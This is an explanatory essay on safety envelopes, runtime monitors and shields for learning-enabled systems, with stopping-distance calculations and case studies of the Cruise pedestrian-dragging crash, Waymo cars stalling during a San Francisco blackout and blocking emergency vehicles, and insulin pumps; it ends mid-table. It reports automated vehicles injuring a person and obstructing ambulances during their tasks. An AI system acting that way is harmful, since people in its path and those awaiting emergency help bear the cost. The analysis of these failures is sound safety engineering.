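# Bounded adaptation and strict enforcement when the assumptions behind safety constraints fail

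## Safety envelopes, their assumptions, and the options when an assumption fails

A safety envelope is a set of states or actions within which a machine has to stay. Its designers choose the set so that staying inside it prevents a stated harm. Examples are a minimum distance to the car in front and a maximum dose for an insulin pump. Envelopes matter most for learning-enabled systems, in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data or keeps learning in use. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers cannot verify such a component beforehand because they do not know how it will behave. They can often verify limits around it instead.

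Every envelope depends on assumptions, which are statements about the environment, the sensors or the machine that must be true for the envelope to prevent the harm. An assumption that was true during testing can become false while the machine is running. One response is strict enforcement, in which the machine keeps applying the original limits, although they may no longer fit the new conditions. Another is bounded adaptation, in which limits or parameters change in use, but only inside an outer bound that the designers fix beforehand and that the adapting component cannot move. Adapted limits may drift, which means that they move gradually to a value that no longer prevents the harm.

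### Filters, monitors and shields

A safety filter applies an envelope by checking each action the rest of the system proposes and replacing any that would take the system outside it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for choosing between the proposed action and the safe one.

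A runtime monitor can also work alone. It checks during operation whether an assumption or a safety property still holds, and raises an alarm if not. An alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out in its account of safety filters.

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a formal specification of assumptions and guarantees. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Their program takes safety rules and a simplified model of the environment, treats them as a game with the environment as the opponent, and excludes every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield therefore has to act well before anything has visibly gone wrong,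 just as a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. It doesn't change the learner's actions when they are safe. The guarantees depend on the model being conservative, meaning that it covers everything the real environment can do. If the real road is more slippery than any road in the model, the shield will place the last safe braking point too close to the edge.

Filters and shields therefore guarantee the system's behavior only if their assumptions hold. Designers have good reasons not to promise more. A car that had to avoid hitting the vehicle in front in every situation would have to assume that every vehicle brakes like a race car, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes. When the assumptions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, and computing a new one while the system is running is very hard, according to *Confidence Composition for Monitors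 of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021).

### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. During its reaction time t it covers a distance of v·t. Then it brakes. Its tyres can slow it by at most μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a number for how well the tyres grip the road. Braking to a standstill takes a further v²/(2μg). The envelope is therefore:

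gap ≥ v·t + v²/(2μg)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it brakes. With μ = 0.7 it needs another 29 m to stop, so the limit is 39 m. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical values of μ as 0.7 to 0.9 on a dry road, 0.4 to 0.7 on a wet one and 0.2 to 0.4 on an icy one. A designer who writes 39 m into the software has therefore assumed a dry road. On ice with μ = 0.3, the car needs 78 m. Even if every part works and the car keeps to the 39 m limit, it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s, with more than half of its kinetic energy left.

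This limit is too loose for the new conditions, but a limit can also be too tight. A designer who wants the car to be safe on almost any surface might assume μ = 0.1. The car would then have to keep a distance of 214 m on every road, including dry roads where 39 m is enough.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the difference between the two errors for one car following another, both at 25 m/s. If the following car brakes at 0.6 to 1.0 g and the leading car at 0.7 to 1.0 g, the safe distance is about 40 m. If the following car may be on ice while the leading car is on good road, the safe distance is 727 m. Other road users would hardly accept gaps that long on a warm summer day.

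Limits that are too tight can also reduce safety. Koopman and colleagues mention capping how hard cars may brake, which would make each car more predictable for the one behind it. A strict cap would lengthen stopping distances and cause other collisions, such as single-car crashes.

The cautious value is not always obvious, so a designer cannot simply lower every uncertain number to be safe. A friction estimate for the car's own tyres is dangerous when it is too high. For the leading car, *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that an estimate that is too low is dangerous, because it makes that car's braking look weaker than it is and the computed gap comes out too small.

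### Four responses to a failed assumption

The simplest response on the icy road is to enforce the 39 m limit strictly. This has the advantage that engineers have tested the limit and know exactly what it is, and the learned component cannot loosen it, but it results in the collision at 15 m/s.

Enforcing a wider worst-case margin, such as 214 m, is also strict enforcement, but the limit rests on a weaker assumption, which can still fail. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that leaves a large gap before following another car into an icy valley. The lead car slides through the bottom and up the far side, then slides backwards into the car behind. They also object to calling a value the "worst case" when anything worse is merely very unlikely, because this hides the remaining uncertainty inside a proof.

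Another option is a fallback, a simpler behaviour that the system switches to when its normal operation can no longer be relied on. The car could slow down to 8 m/s, at which it can stop within 37 m even if μ is 0.1. This requires a monitor that raises the alarm early enough for the car to respond. At 20 m/s on the icy road, an alarm less than 78 m before the obstacle is too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a deadline for every monitored condition, along with the signal, the threshold, the required response and who is responsible for it.

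Friction is hard to monitor. Engineers have long worked on estimating it from a car's own sensors, but the available maximum is observable only at the limits of tyre grip, according to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026). Gentle driving therefore provides little information about how hard a car could brake, and only for the road already under its wheels.

Under bounded adaptation, the car estimates μ and recomputes its limit from the estimate. If the designers allow estimates between 0.1 and 0.7, the limit can move between 214 m and 39 m, and even an absurd estimate of 2.0 cannot bring it below 39 m. But the outer bound permits 39 m, which is fatal on ice. To make the loosest permitted limit safe on every road, the designers would have to set it at 214 m, and the adaptation could then only widen the gap further. The outer bound limits the damage from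 a bad estimate, but the car's safety on ice depends on the estimate being good. Adaptation therefore replaces the assumption that friction is at least 0.7 with the assumption that the estimate is not too high. Even a small error can cause a collision. If μ is 0.3 and the car estimates 0.35, it keeps 68 m and hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s. Drift can consist of a series of such errors, none of which looks alarming.

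Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, compared a fixed envelope with an adapted one in a driving simulator. In their system, a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy from the front camera image every two seconds. A table converts each answer into a friction value (0.8, 0.4 or 0.2), which determines the envelope. The model can only choose among these three entries, so the table serves as an outer bound.

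In the hardest test, a leading car suddenly braked to a stop. On dry road every controller succeeded. On snow, the controller with the adapted envelope succeeded in all 18 runs, the one with an envelope fixed at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8 succeeded in 9, and the one with no envelope succeeded once. The controller with the fixed envelope mostly failed by leaving the lane, because it steered and braked as if the road were dry. Even limits set for the wrong road surface were much better than none, which supports strict enforcement.

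The test conditions favour adaptation. Yang and colleagues calibrated the friction table to the simulator, and their model was trained on images from the same simulator, where it recognised the road surface 99.4% of the time. The experiment therefore measures what adaptation gains when the estimate is almost always right, and it does not include black ice that looks like wet asphalt.

Koopman and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps most of the rigour of fixed limits. They divide a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, into many small regions, such as "flat, dry, divided highway" or "possible ice patches", and prove a fixed limit for each. The car adapts in bounded steps by switching between regions as conditions change, and outside all of them it enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping. Nothing adapts within a region, so the proof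 holds there and the only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) develops a more ambitious variant, using an autonomous ship as its example, in which the system computes a new controller once conditions have left the domain and verifies it before use.

### What the specification requires once the assumption is false

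*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines a consequence of conditional guarantees in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. The specification usually has the form Ass → Gua, meaning that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so as soon as an assumption is false, every behaviour of the controller satisfies the specification.

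Their example is an air-traffic system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving all planes still satisfies the specification. A sensible controller would make the extra plane wait, or respond a little more slowly to every plane. The specification doesn't favor the sensible controller, so a synthesis program may well produce the other one, for instance because ignoring all further requests allows a smaller circuit.

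Bloem and colleagues therefore set four goals for a system:

- *Be correct*: fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- *Don't be lazy*: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions are false.
- *Never give up*: if the guarantees are out of reach in the worst case, try to fulfil them anyway when circumstances permit.
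- *Cooperate*: where possible, help the environment to fulfil the assumptions, or at least allow it to.

*Don't be lazy* applies when the system can still enforce its guarantees, fully or in part. *Never give up* applies when it cannot enforce them but may still meet them if worst-case conditions do not occur. The air-traffic system may be able to handle far more than 100 planes as long as they do not all declare an emergency at once. On the icy road, the car should brake as hard as the tyres allow even though it can no longer be sure of stopping, because the obstacle may be another car that drives away. *Cooperate* is needed because a controller whose behaviour can make an assumption false could satisfy its specification that way. Similarly, a football coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured could keep the promise by injuring a player.

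The plain implication meets only one of the four goals, being correct. Bloem and colleagues reviewed ten alternatives and found none that meets all four goals. Robust synthesis measures how badly the environment violates the assumptions and keeps the violation of the guarantees in proportion. It does this only for the worst case, so the controller may still do less than it could in a more favourable environment. Handing over to a human operator does well on the goal of never giving up. The method they describe warns the operator some steps ahead, and only if the environment is behaving in a way that leads to failure, but it requires an operator who is able to take over. Another approach, specification repair, rewrites the system's specification after a violation. Bloem and colleagues suspect that no perfect solution exists, because the right behaviour may depend on the application.

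Some designs deliberately loosen their restrictions when an assumption fails. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer, Justified Speculative Control, that restricts a learning system to verified actions until the environment stops behaving as the safety proof assumed. After that, the learner may also choose actions that the proof would have excluded. This makes some sense, because a proof based on a wrong model no longer separates safe actions from unsafe ones. But the old limits can still be useful, as the snow runs of the fixed envelope show. Without the proof, the designer needs other evidence to decide how far to trust a limit, and the answer will differ between a limit that is slightly off and one that rests on a completely wrong model.

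### Detecting a shift and detecting danger

Fallbacks and adaptation both require the system to detect that something has changed. Many methods look for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions engineers designed or trained a system for and those it operates in. Some shifts are harmless, and a car is safer if the road has more grip than the designers assumed. A dangerous change can also be hard to detect, because a camera image may look ordinary when a thin layer of ice forms on asphalt.

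In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrated the harmless case with a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained a small neural network on the task, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the movements looked very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical. On average, the network coped with different pole masses, but it did worse under stronger gravity and for a certain range of pole lengths. A detector that reacted to every unfamiliar movement would have raised many false alarms.

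Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both kinds of mistake a monitor can make when checking a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft: accepting images that the model gets wrong (the residual hazard) and rejecting images that it gets right (the availability cost). Their shift detector compares simple properties of each image, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the model misread 29% of the images. The detector rejected nearly all of these, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the model had read correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model misread 39% of the images, and the detector accepted about 85% of those.

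Adding two other monitors to the shift detector did not remove the trade-off. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the design domain, and the other looked for unusual activity inside the model. On ordinary test images, the three together caught about half of the model's errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the model had read those correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical use.

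A monitor can also watch the assumptions themselves. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues apply this idea to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof depends on six assumptions, including that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts and that the obstacle detector misses nothing. Murky water or a strong current can make such assumptions false. Ruchkin and colleagues propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining the estimates into one confidence value for the whole guarantee.

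The combined confidence must take into account only the assumptions that matter at the moment. For example, the accuracy of the detector's distance readings is irrelevant while it reports no obstacle. Counting irrelevant assumptions would often make the confidence needlessly low. Even when they are excluded, low confidence does not prove danger. A car that happens to be 100 m from the nearest obstacle is safe at μ = 0.3 although its assumption is false. In their fuller paper, Ruchkin and colleagues show that the confidence value tracks the real chance of safety only under certain conditions, one of which is that a violated assumption would probably lead to a failure.

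Researchers disagree about how a system should respond to an alarm. The common approach is "detect and abstain": when a detector reports a shift, the learned component makes no decision. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that this approach needlessly flags conditions the system could have handled. They point to medical monitors, where excessive alarms have caused alarm fatigue and put patients at risk. Abstaining also leads to inaction, a serious problem when no human is there to take over. They propose monitoring the safety property directly and, when a shift does harm the system, recovering by modifying the incoming data so that the learned component can keep making decisions.

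The disagreement is largely about how much harm a false alarm does. Ruchkin and colleagues, including Lee, had based their measure of a monitor's caution on the view that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". That holds where a safe fallback exists, as when a delivery robot can stop on the pavement and lose a minute, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Lin and Lee also do not address one argument for abstention, which is that a detector that uses only the input does not depend on the model that may be failing. In the runway experiment, the monitor that used the model's internals caught only about a quarter of the errors in heavy fog, while the shift detector caught nearly all of them.

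Monitoring safety directly also requires assumptions. The monitor of Lin and colleagues predicts the system's movement over the next five time steps and raises an alarm if the predicted safety margin is too small. A conformal method adjusts the alarm threshold to recent prediction errors. The monitor makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the obstacles and the system's own state, and fog or a damaged sensor can make that knowledge unavailable.

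The evidence for recovery is even narrower. Lin and Lee's example is a program that applies a sequence of corrections, such as removing noise, to bring images closer to the training data. In tests on image classifiers, it restored part of the lost accuracy. It can help when an assumption about perception fails, but not when the failed assumption is about the physical world. For example, a cleaner image of an icy road may help the car detect the obstacle sooner, but it doesn't shorten the 78 m the car needs to stop.

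## Robotaxis that follow fixed rules in scenes the rules did not foresee

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a robotaxi can nearly always stop, so its designers rely heavily on stopping as a fallback. SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should end up in. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest achievable.

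A car parked at the kerb clearly meets this definition, but it is less clear whether a car stopped in a traffic lane does. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard for such stops to the definition. In his view, a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 automation, which still depends on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

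To reach the kerb, the car has to keep driving just after something has gone wrong, when its perception of its surroundings may be least reliable. Staying where it is avoids that risk but leaves an obstacle in the road. Designers have to write a rule in advance for choosing between the two.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street there against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

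Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the rule behind this movement. After a collision, one subsystem determined whether the car pulled over out of traffic or remained stationary, based on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, which is reasonable after a scrape along the side because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But the rule relied on the assumption that the subsystem could distinguish such a scrape from a collision that left a person under the car. With a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, the subsystem failed to make that distinction and registered a side impact.

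Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The woman enters the car's lane about 6.5 m ahead. Braking at this point would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering. |
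| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over. |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement. |
| within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio. |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car. |
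| 8.8 s | The car stops for good. |

Exponent found three errors behind the decision to pull over, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. The car's body hid much of her from its lidar (laser distance sensors). Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

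Koopman objects above all to the speed of the second movement. The car waited one-twentieth of a second before driving on, while the remote staff needed several seconds to connect, so they could not prevent it. The software had braked because something that might be a person was in the road ahead, and moments earlier it had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away. Koopman argues that the car should therefore have stayed still until a human had looked. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

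A monitor meant for a different problem ended the dragging when it detected that the car was not moving as commanded and put the car into a degraded mode. The monitor did not identify the cause, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). This simple check on the car's own motion worked after the much more elaborate perception system had failed, though it took about four seconds from the start of the pullover to react and another three to bring the car to rest.

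Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the collision subsystem. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash. The company estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, its cars had by then driven a little over five million miles. Even at the higher rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance is only about 0.5. Experience on the road was therefore unlikely to reveal the flaw before it injured someone.

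Koopman suspects that public criticism was part of the reason designers had the car move so soon after a collision. Earlier Cruise cars had become stranded and blocked traffic in widely reported incidents. If so, the pullover rule was a correction for cars that stopped too readily.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. The rule worked well that day, when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

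The trouble came from an extra precaution: a car at a dark signal sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission in a filing that answers usually come promptly. The company had introduced the check early in its deployment, and the check had worked in smaller outages. The check depends on the assumption that a worker will soon be free. That assumption is safe when cars get into difficulty at different times and for different reasons, but a large power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same difficulty at once.

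Delays in such a system stay short until requests arrive faster than operators can answer them, and then keep growing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars would hardly wait. At 80, the queue would grow by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request would have 300 others ahead of it and wait more than four minutes. The waiting cars would also hold up the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis.

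Images showed robotaxis blocking one another. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request independently. He also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

In Waymo's account of the day, some signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for hours. The overload began at about 5 pm, when the requests started to far exceed their usual number. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had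 to retrieve the car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists some of the consequences. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car so that more units could get in. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

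The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but could not immediately remove the cars already on the street.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars, and called it an "operational management failure". The cars followed their rule as designed, but an assumption about the company's staffing failed. A monitor on each car could check its cameras and its estimates of the road without finding anything wrong, so Waymo needed a monitor for the whole fleet.

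Waymo has since built an internal alert that is triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told city supervisors that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic signals.

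This is a modest form of bounded adaptation. The four-way stop rule still applies everywhere, and the company relaxes only the requirement to ask first, and only in a marked region. There, the company assumes that a signal that looks dark is dark. Waymo says the check was meant to keep cars from proceeding through a junction inappropriately, which could happen if a truck hid a working light and the car took the signal for a dead one. That mistake is less likely where most lights are dark. But some signals in or near the region may still work, and drivers on the cross street would then have a green light and no reason to stop. The safety of the change depends on how accurately the company draws the region and how quickly it removes the marking when the power returns.

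The new arrangement also needs a working connection to the cars. Smith notes that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote assistance. They could not have received a regional marking either. San Francisco's agencies are thinking of an earthquake, which could cut power and communications and start fires at the same time.

### Interference with first responders

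On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Blocking an ambulance and driving into a fire scene are different kinds of failure. Driverless cars are generally programmed to stop and request help when their software is uncertain, as Koopman explained to Fortune. This assumes that other people can get past the stopped car or wait. A fire engine in a narrow street can do neither. When a car drives past flares into an emergency scene, its software has presumably not detected anything unusual, so the rule for handling uncertainty never takes effect. Making the cars stop more readily might keep some of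 them out of emergency scenes, but it would also put more stationary cars in the way of ambulances.

Moving a stopped car takes time that the crew needs for other work. In the usual sequence described by SFMTA, firefighters approach the car and try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. City officials and Waymo agree that the present arrangement relies too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

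NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the safety engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. The agency also denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers' judgements about what is too unlikely to plan for have proved unreliable. Koopman reports that after the October 2023 crash, Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could be expected to keep track of a pedestrian in such an accident. He argues that such judgements should not override methodical safety engineering.

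In the letter, NHTSA told developers to concentrate resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of the month. The agency mentioned its enforcement powers, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted that it specified no penalties. It also didn't set a target, such as a maximum time for clearing a blocked street, or ask for public replies, so outsiders have no common measure for comparing the companies' answers.

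At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised to San Francisco's supervisors and described the blackout changes and better staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into the cars' software. Waymo's representative could not commit to that, KQED reported. During the blackout, dispatchers had sent two such messages about the burning building, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units.

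Later reports suggest that the problem persisted. According to Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, first-responder leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, appeared to be "backsliding". On 4 July 2026, four days before NHTSA's letter, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, as KQED reported. An update designed for blackouts does not address that kind of event.

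California has chosen a requirement that is easier to check. From 1 July 2026, state law requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The law addresses the time dispatchers spent on hold but not what the person who answers can do. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated remote assistance and found that companies' standards and qualifications for this work vary widely. The same rule, to stop and ask for help, can therefore be much safer at one company than at another.

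### School buses and the test of a revised rule

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. The rule is simple, but a car can obey it only if its software recognises the signal in time and keeps waiting until the bus has finished its stop. Some Waymo cars drove past stopped buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to correct the behaviour.

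In November 2026, eleven months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to examine whether the update had stopped the robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query is not a finding that the update failed.

When a company changes a safety rule, it makes a new claim about how its cars will behave, and the evidence for the old rule does not support that claim. Cruise said its updated car would have stayed still on 2 October 2023. That test is necessary, but it covers only one scene, which the engineers already knew. It does not show how the car responds to a cyclist or to a person trapped under its rear, or whether it now stays stopped in fast traffic after minor scrapes that it used to handle well. Waymo's blackout update needs a similar check for junctions where the car no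 longer requests confirmation and the light turns out to be working.

The rarer a dangerous scene is, the more road driving it takes to gather evidence about it. If a failure happens at an average rate of r per mile, independently each time, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million miles therefore has to drive 30 million miles without one. For once in 100 million miles, it needs 300 million. Cruise estimated that its collision fault occurred between once in 10 million and once in 100 million miles, and the company had driven about five million. So it had to rely on simulations and historical driving data, which took about three weeks to review.

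School buses are a much easier case because robotaxis meet them often. If a company logged every encounter with a stopped bus, including those the car handled correctly, it should be able to detect a failed update fairly quickly. Complaints from schools and bus drivers reveal some of the failures but not the number of encounters, so they cannot replace such a log.

Citywide blackouts are too rare for companies to rely on them to test their emergency plans. San Francisco's agencies asked the Public Utilities Commission to require companies to test these plans with local authorities in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. A drill could show whether the region marking reaches the cars in time and how many requests the remote staff can handle. The city had some warning before the blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency in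 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Stopping as the default

There is still a good case for making cars stop in uncertain situations. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and stopping requires less understanding of the surroundings than any other manoeuvre. It also gives a human time to assess the scene. If the Cruise car had stayed where it was, it would not have dragged the woman. Koopman accepts the disruption to traffic and considers a brief wait for remote staff after a collision justified, regardless of public pressure to keep the road clear.

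Crash rates also favour cautious fleets. According to KQED, Waymo said at the March 2026 hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. A critic of rigid rules has to take this into account, because a fleet that stalls in a blackout may still prevent far more injuries over a year than it causes.

The figure is less informative about the stopping rule. It is the company's own comparison, and it covers the whole driving system, including the sensors, the choice of speed and the absence of drunk or tired drivers. Most of the miles were presumably driven on ordinary days, when the rules' assumptions hold. The figure also counts only crashes, so it excludes any harm a patient suffers because an ambulance is 40 minutes late.

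Stopping can also cause crashes. Cruise later recalled cars that braked unexpectedly, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* gives the danger as a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. Stopping is a good default when following drivers can react, nobody urgently needs the space and help will come soon. A company can check from its own control room whether help will come soon, and it could keep fewer cars on the road when its remote staff are close to their limit. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the requests had begun to far exceed their usual level.

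Incident records are a weak basis for deciding how readily a car should stop, because some omit the most important fact and others arrive late. Koopman found that Cruise did not mention in its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged the woman. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a public hearing in January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Waymo disclosed its count of stops three weeks later, but San Francisco still had no access to the durations and locations, which it would need to work out which stops had delayed an emergency vehicle.

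The counts can be too high or too low. Waymo's 1,593 stops include some that ordinary congestion caused, and the company says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, because staff dealing with an emergency had little time to write reports. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four such incidents.

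Harms that a rule prevented are the hardest to count, because nobody files a report when a car waits at a dark junction and no collision follows. Waymo could estimate them for the confirmation check by counting how often a remote worker told a waiting car not to proceed, then simulating what would have happened if the car had gone ahead. Its account of the outage includes no such number. If workers refused one request in a hundred, removing the check could send cars wrongly into junctions many times in a large blackout. If they almost never refused, the check prevented very little harm while delaying an ambulance.

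## Insulin pumps that leave automatic control at fixed limits

An automated insulin pump hands the problem to a person when a check on its inputs fails, much as a robotaxi does when it stops and asks for help. Clinics see pump users regularly for months or years, so researchers can measure what happens after the handover.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which in severe cases leads to seizures, coma or death. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years and can bring on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and for correcting high glucose.

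A hybrid closed-loop pump sets the basal flow automatically from the readings of a glucose sensor under the skin. It is "hybrid" because the wearer must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The first one on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in September 2016. Every five minutes its algorithm adjusts the basal flow to bring glucose towards a target of 120 mg/dL, as Cai explains in *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*. The *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* classes the algorithm as a proportional-integral-derivative controller. This standard type responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing.

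The algorithm also adapts to the wearer. In Auto Mode, the pump's automatic mode, the basal flow depends on both the sensor readings and the wearer's recent insulin needs, according to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*. The pump therefore has to deliver insulin for at least 48 hours before anyone can turn on Auto Mode for the first time, according to Medtronic's *Before using Auto Mode*. This adaptation is bounded because the algorithm can move the flow only between a minimum and a maximum.

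### When the 670G gives up automatic control

The 670G also limits how long the algorithm may run at either bound and checks the sensor. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the conditions and times below. The assumptions in the last column are inferences from how the controller works.

| Condition | Time limit | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
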